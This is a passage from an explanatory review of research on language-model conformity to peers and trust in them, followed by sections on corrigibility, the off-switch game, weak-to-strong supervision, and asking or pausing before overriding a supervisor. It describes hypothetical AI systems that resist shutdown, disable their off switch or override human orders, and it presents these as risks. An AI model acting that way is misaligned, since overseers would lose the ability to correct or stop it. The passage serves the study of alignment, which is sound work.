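More capable models followed the crowd less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and how far its choices were from those it made independently was −0.85. Under weak influence, the correlation was −0.55, which could be due to chance.

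*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that assess applications one after another. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent of errors. But high agreement alone does not show a cascade, since copies of one model reading the same application might agree anyway. Hashemi and colleagues could distinguish a cascade from independent agreement because they also had agents choose independently. Size is also not the same as capability, and a large model without reasoning training may still be easy to sway.

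A cascade also depends on how many others an agent can see. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 copies of a small Mistral model in simulated social networks. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. When a fifth of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the chance that the agent would share it was at most 1 per cent if it had ten contacts, but between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post, if it had 100.

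The wording of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts shared a post, the agent had an 82 per cent chance of sharing it too if it supported gun rights, but at most a 23 per cent chance if it was one of the other three posts, which were about migration and the police. In a sparse network, only the gun-rights post jumped from a few starting agents to most of the population. In a denser network, a post had to start with between 6 and 21 per cent of agents sharing it to reach half of them.

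These agents had instructions to maximise engagement, which may have encouraged them to share whatever was popular. They also had no memory and received no rewards, so they couldn't learn that following was a mistake. Baumann and Starnini could predict most of the cascades from single agents' answers if they had measured those answers for each number of contacts. A developer could use the same method to test how prone a group is to cascades before connecting its agents.

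## Can language models resist wrong peers and still accept right ones?

When a question has a right answer, unlike the choice of a song to recommend, an agent that follows its peers can lose a right answer it already had or gain one it lacked. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often each happens in 23 language models with downloadable weights. These models saw only their peers' answers, unlike the agents that could see one another's payoffs.

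### Two rates instead of one

Resistance is the share of a model's right answers that it keeps when its peers all give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when its peers all give the right one:

$$R=P(\text{right at the end}\mid\text{right alone, peers wrong})$$

$$C=P(\text{right at the end}\mid\text{wrong alone, peers right})$$

Researchers who want to reduce conformity, or changing an answer to match a group, have mostly tried to increase resistance. But if the peers in a test are always wrong, a model that never changes an answer scores higher than one that keeps 90 per cent of its right answers and corrects 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Refusing to change an answer looks the same as judging each claim on its merits until the group is right. In 1965 the psychologist Richard Willis called the first anticonformity and the second independence.

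The two rates also show whether a model can tell good peers from bad ones. If it switches with the same probability $s$ whether its peers are right or wrong, then $R=1-s$ and $C=s$, so the rates add up to 100 per cent. A higher total means that the model switches more often when its peers are right than when they are wrong.

### How often a group overturns a right answer

Each model in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading that four peers agreed on a different answer. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects; GPQA, which has very hard science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for single facts without offering options. When the peers were wrong, the models replaced a right answer with the peers' answer 22.8 per cent of the time on MMLU, 54.8 per cent on GPQA and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA.

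| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% | 134.5% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% | 111.1% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% | 112.1% |

Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no basis for keeping. To allow for this, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when a single peer gave a wrong one. With four peers, models still gave up 14.7 per cent of these answers on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA.

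Conformity depended on what a model knew, not on its size. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their conformity was −0.92. It makes sense to listen more when you know less, and the models corrected more of their mistakes on the harder question sets. But on SimpleQA they accepted almost any answer that four peers agreed on. Peers who sounded certain were less persuasive than peers who only gave an answer. Adding a one-line reason made peers slightly more persuasive.

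### Why a new instruction only moves the balance

Hussain and Nielbo tried six remedies, four from earlier research and two of their own. The table shows how five of them changed the two rates, in percentage points:

| Remedy | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dissenting peer with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
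| Give the model a confident, independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Ask it to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Ask it to judge on the merits and move only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Have it reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The remaining remedy also made models more resistant to wrong peers and less receptive to right ones. When the researchers plotted resistance against receptivity, the models with no remedy and those given any remedy except reasoning fell close to a single downward line. This was true even of the instruction to judge on the merits, which the researchers wrote to avoid this trade-off.

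Telling a model to stand firm can make it more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to right ones, because the model has the same information in both cases, which is that its peers gave a different answer. Suppose a model is confident in 70 of its 100 right answers and 40 of its 100 wrong ones. When peers disagree, it keeps every confident answer and gives up half of the others, so its resistance is 85 per cent and its receptivity is 30 per cent. An instruction to stand firm might make it keep nine in ten of the answers it is unsure of. Resistance would then rise to 97 per cent, but receptivity would fall to 6 per cent.

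If the model rechecks its unsure answers by a method that is right 80 per cent of the time, resistance rises to 94 per cent and receptivity rises to 48 per cent, because the check gives it new evidence about which of those answers to keep.

On MMLU, asking models to reflect lowered receptivity by almost two points for each point of resistance it added. That is worthwhile only if the model is right and its peers wrong about twice as often as the reverse, so a developer would have to know how reliable the peers are to decide whether to ask for reflection.

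On MMLU, reasoning did better than the line predicted, but both gains could have been due to chance. Hussain and Nielbo then separated the 20 subjects in which a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that depend mostly on recall. In the first group, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7 to 77.9 per cent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5. In the recall subjects it made no clear difference. On GPQA, where the models could rarely complete a derivation, reasoning raised one rate while lowering the other, like the rest. The split between subjects should be treated with caution because the researchers made it after seeing the overall results, although a person who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

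The rise in receptivity may also have little to do with the peers. A model that answers too quickly, gets it wrong and then works out the right answer counts as receptive even if it ignored its peers. None of the experiment's 19 conditions had models reason without peers, so there is no way to separate the peers' influence from the effect of the model's own reasoning.

Models can correct themselves without being given an answer. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), a user replied only that the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. With 96 tokens to respond, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong MMLU answers and abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, these rates rose to 43.2 and 13.6 per cent.

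Whether such a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If that share is $a$, the model corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,c-a\,k$$

which is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B with room to reason, the threshold is 76 per cent. It started at 66 per cent and gained 5.7 points. A model with the same habits that started at 90 per cent would lose about 8.

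Lee also tried to stop the model from giving in by changing its internal activity directly. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, the change cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1 per cent to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The trade-off therefore does not come only from the wording of the prompt.

### Do wrong peers have more influence than right ones?

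Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four models with seven to nine billion parameters the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their right answers when the peers were divided and 62.9 per cent when all six were wrong. They corrected 32.7 per cent of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5 per cent when all six were right. Unanimity therefore raised the rate of abandoning right answers by about 47 percentage points, but the rate of correcting wrong ones by only about 19.

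This comparison exaggerates the difference. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The group therefore already favoured the right answer, which makes the baseline low for harm and high for benefit. The questions a model gets wrong are also probably harder, as Qu and colleagues point out.

Hussain and Nielbo's study found the opposite pattern. On all three sets of questions, right peers corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than wrong peers overturned right ones. Qu's average also combines models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, abandoning 95.5 per cent of its right answers and correcting 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers, abandoning 18.4 per cent of its right ones and correcting 5.0 per cent of its wrong ones. There is good evidence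 that a unanimous wrong group can make models abandon many right answers, but not that wrong peers are generally more persuasive than right ones.

The two studies' results on reasoning also seem to conflict. In Qu's experiment, step-by-step reasoning cut the share of right answers lost to unanimous wrong peers from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but it made the models less willing to accept corrections. The conflict may come from when the models reasoned. Qu's models had also reasoned before their first answer, and could reread that reasoning when they answered again. Their remaining mistakes were ones that reasoning had already failed to prevent, and each came with an argument for it. Hussain and Nielbo's models first answered without reasoning, so the later derivation gave them something new.

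### Experts, friends and models of the same kind

Without payoffs or a track record, a model may fall back on what it is told about its peers. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers that supposedly came from experts, friends or other language models. Whatever the label, the answers were right half the time. When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave that answer this often:

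| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends influenced the tested models about as much as other language models did. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models usually kept their own answer, but 81 to 95 per cent of their changes were towards the expert's answer.

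The label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, but the models had no information that would show this. Nine real experts who agree are usually worth listening to, so trusting them at first is reasonable. Continuing to trust them after they had repeatedly been wrong would be a mistake, but Bajaj and Tiganj note that they didn't test whether the models do this.

The effect of an arbitrary label is harder to defend. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) told 12 models that they belonged to a blue group and that their seven peers were either blue or green. All seven peers gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when nobody had a group, 16.4 per cent when the peers were blue and 4.2 per cent when they were green. The models also conformed more to peers labelled as AI assistants (17.4 per cent) than to peers labelled as humans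 (11.8 per cent), although the rate for humans was not clearly different from the rate without labels.

The colours changed the models' answers even though they had nothing to do with accuracy. Soffer and colleagues used only wrong majorities, so their experiment can't show whether the models would have rejected green peers just as readily when those peers were right. A developer who looked only at the results for green peers might therefore think that the label had made the models more careful.

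A single ally with the right answer greatly reduces conformity in people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, conformity fell from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. Soffer and colleagues found that an ally from the majority's own group did not change the models' conformity. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent on average across the three kinds of label they tested. Having the models reason before answering removed most of these effects and halved conformity to peers without labels.

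Job titles can also influence models. Qu and colleagues called some peers "team leader" or "research director", titles that are little evidence of skill at logic puzzles. Giving one peer in a divided group such a title raised the share of right answers the models lost from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent. Increasing the number of titled peers from one to five made the models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those peers' answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each extra title also meant one more peer for that answer and one fewer against it. The size of the majority could therefore explain much of the rise.

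### Training on good and bad persuasion

Training can make models better at both resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones, which instructions alone have not done. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several replies, some yielding and some resisting, so the conversation branched. The researchers scored each reply by how many right answers it and its continuations contained. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair. Resisting was the better choice in half of the training examples, and accepting was better in the other half.

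They compared this with training on only one kind of example. The test mixed cases in which a model should keep a right answer with cases in which it should accept a correction:

| Training | Llama 8B keeps right answer | Llama 8B accepts correction | Llama 70B keeps right answer | Llama 70B accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Accepting only | 28% | 57% | 42% | 66% |
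| Resisting only | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Training the models only to resist wrong peers left them almost unable to accept corrections. Balanced training improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of right ones in the two Llama models. In a third model, Mistral-7B, it raised resistance from 25 to 53 per cent but lowered acceptance from 66 to 59 per cent.

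To find out what the smaller Llama model had learned from the training, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when it would switch answers. They could do so 96 per cent of the time using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Models can often recognise a right answer that they failed to produce, so the network already contained the evidence it needed to do better, and training seems to have made the model use it.

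The method also helped in teams. When an untrained 70B model discussed questions with an untrained 8B model, the result depended heavily on which spoke first, and the weaker model often made the stronger one do worse. Balanced training of the 70B model removed most of the effect of speaking order. However, a model that compares plausibility will still accept a falsehood it rates as more plausible than the truth, even from a peer that has misled it many times.

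Training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, can make models reject correct suggestions, just as training only on resistance can. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which models had answered 1,000 questions wrongly and a user then hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models trained to imitate examples of not giving in accepted 27 to 47 per cent of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, accepted 65 to 80 per cent and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

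Some evaluations would miss a loss of receptivity to right suggestions. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers trained models to answer a question containing a user's wrong suggestion as they would without the suggestion. They then measured how often models picked a suggested answer and how accurate they were on questions without suggestions. Neither measure shows whether a model still accepts right suggestions, and a model that always answered as it would have alone would have zero receptivity to them.

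### Learning who has been right before

Preschool children often stop relying on a speaker who has made mistakes, which requires them to remember who said what. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) gave models a similar history, but it recorded how often each peer had agreed with the model, not how often the peer had been right. A peer that shared all the model's mistakes would look perfectly reliable. Reinforcement learning with these histories produced the best overall accuracy of the methods they tried, but also widened the gap between the models' accuracy alone and their accuracy among peers.

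*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models with three billion weights each a history of five rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong. The models then saw both peers' answers to a new question, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for answering it correctly.

This training taught the models little about whom to trust. The researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question, which should mislead any model that relies on the peers' track records. When the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy changed by −5.4 to +2.7 points, so the models were mostly judging the current explanations. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 73.0 to 5.4 per cent. One of the two had always been right during training, so the models had no need to learn what to do when neither was, and the training of DeepMind's sphere-visiting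 agent had the same gap.

Zhou and colleagues then divided the task into two steps. The model first read only the history and named the most reliable peer, earning a separate reward if it was right. It then answered the new question, seeing its own verdict but not the history. On mathematics questions with visible reasoning, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 100 per cent. Adding the reward without separating the steps made the models worse, because they learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

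The history showed each peer's answers but not which were right, so a model had to judge that from its own knowledge. This limits how much a weak model can gain. With four peers and GPQA questions, trained models with four and eight billion parameters named the reliable peer 40 to 53 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Stronger models did so at least 85 per cent of the time without any such training.

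But the more a model relied on the record, the more it lost when a trusted peer went wrong. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash, which followed the two steps without extra training, scored as follows:

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini answers alone | 90.0% |
| The trusted peer is right | 97.5% |
| The trusted peer is wrong for the first time | 35.0% |
| All the peers are wrong | 35.0% |
| All the peers are wrong, but Gemini first works out its own answer | 55.0% |

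The test had only 40 questions, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Some loss was unavoidable, because a peer's past answers can't be used to detect a failure before it happens. But five right answers out of five are weak evidence that a peer is reliable. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, a peer with that record should be expected to be right about 86 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Gemini was alone. GPT-5-mini was better at resisting wrong peers while still accepting right ones, and its accuracy fell only from 85 to 75 per cent when its trusted peer went wrong.

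Training can make a model use a peer's track record, at least when the record is complete before the question arrives. Zhou's training didn't teach a model to revise its trust after a peer's latest failure, because only one new question followed each history, so the model never had to decide whether to trust that peer again. The researchers suggest adding misleading peers to the training but haven't tested this.

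Some capable models already revise their trust without such training. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), six models played repeated games with a scripted teammate and could use part of a limited budget to check its work. The four more capable models checked a reliable teammate about 60 to 85 per cent less than the same models did without memory of earlier games. When the teammate then failed, they checked more again. The smaller models formed little or no trust.

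Responding to a failure is easier than judging how much to respond. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model made three decisions about relying on, checking or helping an imperfect partner. They specified every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best choice at each point. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 97 per cent of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent.

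In 36 further pairs of cases, Chu and Huang changed only the partner's history or the process behind it. Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its choice when it should have and kept it otherwise, but it chose the best action in both cases in only 86 per cent of pairs. For example, it picked a contract with more protection than it needed after a partner's success, and one with even more protection after a failure. It also paid for checks in 29 of 32 scenarios where they weren't worth the price. These models were given the rules of their partners' behaviour, whereas an agent among unfamiliar peers would have to learn from experience how often they fail.

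## What changes when the failing demonstrator is also the supervisor?

The partners in Chu and Huang's scenarios could fail, but they had no power over the model. A person who supervises an AI agent may show it how to do a task, judge its work, correct it and shut it down. If that person turns out to be bad at the task, the agent should copy them less, but that doesn't mean it should also resist correction.

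### Skill and authority

Suppose a warehouse supervisor shows a robot how to stack boxes, and the stacks keep falling over. The robot has a good reason to abandon the supervisor's method, but not to ignore the supervisor's order to stop.

An agent should defer less to a person's skill as evidence of failure builds up, because that deference is useful only while the person is the better guide. Its deference to a supervisor's authority to correct or stop it shouldn't fall in the same way, because this is a safeguard for when the agent's own judgement is wrong, including its judgement of whether the supervisor is failing. If the agent deferred less whenever it calculated that it knew better, people would lose the safeguard when they most needed it.

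*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an AI system that resists correction to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to avoid being fired. An employer's power to fire an employee can be useful even if the employer is no better at the employee's job. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

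### Who is right when they disagree?

An agent that stops following when its own payoff estimate favours acting alone is only as safe as that estimate. Suppose a human and an agent choose between two options and make their mistakes independently. The human is right 80 per cent of the time and the agent 90 per cent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

$$0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.18+0.08=0.26$$

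The agent is right in 69 per cent of those disagreements (0.18 out of 0.26). If the agent is right only 70 per cent of the time, the two disagree in 38 per cent of cases, and the agent is right in 37 per cent of those.

If an agent overrides the human in every disagreement, the final decisions are as accurate as the agent's own judgement. When the human is right 80 per cent of the time, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise accuracy to 90 per cent. An agent that estimates its accuracy at 90 per cent when it is really 70 would follow the same rule and lower accuracy to 70 per cent.

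The agent might notice that it disagrees with the human in 38 per cent of cases instead of the 26 per cent it expected. But an agent that was right 90 per cent of the time would also disagree that often with a human who was right only 65 per cent of the time. An agent that is sure of its own ability would therefore conclude that the human is worse than it thought. To find out which of them has the problem, someone has to check who was right in at least some of the cases.

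### When disobedience helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when a robot can serve a person better by disobeying. In their model, the person orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to follow the order. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what determines it. The reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

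$$R(s,a)=\theta^{\top}\phi(s,a)$$

where $\phi$ lists the action's features, such as speed and comfort, and $\theta$ holds the weight that the person gives to each. The person sometimes gives a bad order, with a probability that shrinks as the loss from it grows. The robot estimates $\theta$ from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model that makes the best use of the evidence does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better unless the person always gives the best order. The robot can work out what the person wants from many orders, even though any one of them may be a mistake. Suppose someone prefers the fast route to work but orders the slow one by mistake 20 per cent of the time. A robot that goes by the majority of nine earlier orders will choose correctly 98 per cent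 of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an obedient robot.

A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose instead the person never makes a mistake but wants the slow route when it snows, and it snows one day in five. If the robot's model has no feature for snow, these orders look the same as those of someone who makes mistakes 20 per cent of the time. The robot therefore takes the fast route every day and overrules the person whenever it snows.

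In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the models made robots more obedient and didn't stop them from eventually reaching the best performance.

The researchers also proposed a way to check whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and tests whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often can't, the robot obeys from then on. This check improved results for robots whose models were missing features without harming the others.

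Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that such a check can miss errors elsewhere in the robot's model. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, a robot learns a person's goal while helping to achieve it.) Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same. It would predict the person's orders perfectly and pass the check, but it might then take the bad action every time.

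### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would benefit from letting a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act immediately and earn $U$, switch itself off and earn nothing, or propose the action and let the person decide. The advantage of letting the person decide is

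$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows the action. If the person allows every good action and stops every bad one, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses Stuart Russell's example of a software assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant estimates that the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice will approve 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is worth 18, so it adds 8 by letting her reject the bad bookings.

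Uncertainty matters because a robot that already knew $U$ would have nothing to learn from the person's decision. Neth also considers a more confident assistant and an Alice whose answer is sometimes wrong. The figure of 31 per cent below comes from applying the same calculation to the first assistant:

| Estimated value of the booking | Book immediately | Ask, if Alice is never wrong | Alice's error rate above which asking does worse |
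|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. They give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, where offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They also warn against making robots as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies has a stronger reason to accept being switched off but is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

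The robot in this game still defers to the person because the person is skilled at judging what they want. It has less reason to defer as it grows more confident or as the person makes more mistakes.

### Can uncertainty keep an agent correctable?

Supporters of the approach could reply to Neth that an assistant is right to ignore a refusal that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if the assistant started with reasonable estimates of what Alice wants. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the assistant's initial estimates, designers have to get those right instead.

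The robot may also have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it could then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. This would do little harm if the robot ended up with an accurate view of people's preferences. But it may never reach one if its starting assumptions rule out what people actually want, and people need the off switch in case the robot has such assumptions.

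In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 50, and a safe action gains 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes the loss look like a large gain. These robots take the risky action and ignore an order to shut down, because no answer from the person could make the action look bad. They lose 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which makes the average result across all robots negative whatever the person does.

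If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because even a robot without the error may then shut itself down to get the reward.

Even a robot with no errors may have a reason not to defer if it knows something the person doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant knows which system the code is for, and only the user knows which system the computer has. The payoffs are:

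| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user could instead make every decision if the assistant said which code it has. But Garber and colleagues found that when the two can share only part of what they know, the best strategy can have the assistant defer less as communication increases. Giving the user more information can have the same effect.

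*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the agent a small set of values that favour accepting correction. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes these values as ranked and notes that they don't require the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences. This approach is closer to deference to authority, because the agent still has a reason to accept a shutdown after it becomes confident about the task.

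### When the supervisor provides the training labels

A supervisor's mistakes are harder to detect when the supervisor's judgement is also the training signal. When DeepMind's sphere-visiting agent copied its guide's mistakes, it received correct penalties, which were evidence that the guide was wrong. An agent rewarded for matching a mistaken supervisor gets no such evidence.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by training strong language models on answers from weaker ones. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

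$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

Here the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about 25 per cent of the gap on a set of language tasks. When students learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

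The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Many agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and a student agrees with it 85 per cent of the time, the student must share at least half of its errors. When the gap in ability was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they copied more of these errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

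Larger students copied fewer errors. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further by rewarding students for confidence in their own answers, even when those answers contradicted the supervisor. This raised the share recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and largest student. They warn that human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because future models will probably understand human behaviour in detail.

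*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations for how students outdo their supervisors: greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely they fit the labels, and stopping before they absorb the errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved for a class of simple students that a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn. They compare two supervisors that both have an average squared error of 5, but one's student has an error of 3 and the other's has an error of 6.

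Li and Cai also describe two situations that can't be told apart without correct answers. A student trained on one supervisor's labels ends up with a squared error 3 points lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 point higher in the other. Someone has to check some of the answers, as in the case of the human and agent who disagree. The number of checks needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, and it can be small even for a complex student.

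A supervisor can pass on its own errors along with useful corrections. In the list experiments, Li and colleagues took a student that often continued past the end of a list and trained it with a teacher that sometimes stopped one item early. The training corrected the student's habit but gave it the teacher's error. A teacher without that error corrected the habit just as completely and introduced no new error.

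*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how a better small model differs from a worse one. It then trains a strong student to change in the same direction from its own starting point, rather than to match a weak teacher.

Much better results are possible on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with four billion weights on labels from one with half a billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap on a set of chatbot preferences. Nine Claude agents then searched for better methods and reached 97 per cent within five days. One of their methods, which recovered 93 per cent, used signs inside the strong model to estimate which answer was true and largely discounted labels that conflicted with them.

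The agents could have their predictions scored against the correct answers as often as they liked, but people supervising a more capable model couldn't provide that scoring. Another of the agents' methods produced no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

Many of these methods reduce copying by giving the student's own predictions more weight than doubtful labels. This helps if the student is usually right when its predictions differ from the labels. If the student is confident but wrong, the same method could discard the labels that would have corrected it.

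### Asking, flagging and pausing

An agent that suspects its supervisor is wrong can raise its concern and still leave the final decision with the supervisor. It can ask before it acts, report the evidence of failure while it follows the order, or pause until someone has looked into the problem.

The earlier example with two options shows how much this can help. Suppose the agent asks about every disagreement, and the human's second look is right 80 per cent of the time:

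| Agent's true accuracy | Always obeys | Always overrides | Asks about disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| 70% | 80% | 70% | 86% |

Asking does best in both rows, so the agent doesn't need to know which row applies. The gain depends on the human actually reconsidering. With the less accurate agent, asking beats obeying only if the human settles more than 63 per cent of disagreements correctly. If a tired supervisor accepted whatever the agent suggested, asking would have the same result as overriding.

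Asking also takes up the supervisor's time. The confident hotel assistant gains only 0.5 by asking, so it would book without asking if the interruption made Alice worse off by more than that. *The Oversight Game* considers when an agent should seek human oversight if people can provide only a limited amount.

Flagging works well when a mistake is easy to reverse. If the supervisor's method produces unstable stacks, the robot can build one, photograph it and suggest another method. A flag is less useful if the damage happens before anyone reads it.

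An agent that follows a mistaken demonstration may still be able to flag the mistake. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's incorrect solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. As it received more of the student's text, its share of correct answers fell from 82 to 29 per cent, and it more often gave the student's wrong answer. It could still recognise errors in the same text when asked to look for them. The researchers tested whether the errors it flagged were real but did not measure how many it missed.

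Pausing is best when a wrong action would do much more harm than a delay. Suppose a right choice gains 1 and a pause gains nothing. When the human and the 90 per cent agent disagree, the agent's choice is right 69 per cent of the time, so pausing is better if a wrong choice loses more than 2.25. But a pause can also do harm, as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

### Should deference to authority be unconditional?

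The main argument for unconditional deference is that an agent can't reliably tell a failing supervisor from a failure in its own judgement, because in both cases it concludes that the supervisor is wrong. Letting the agent stop deferring when it is very confident wouldn't help with Carey's faulty robot, which was certain that the risky action was good.

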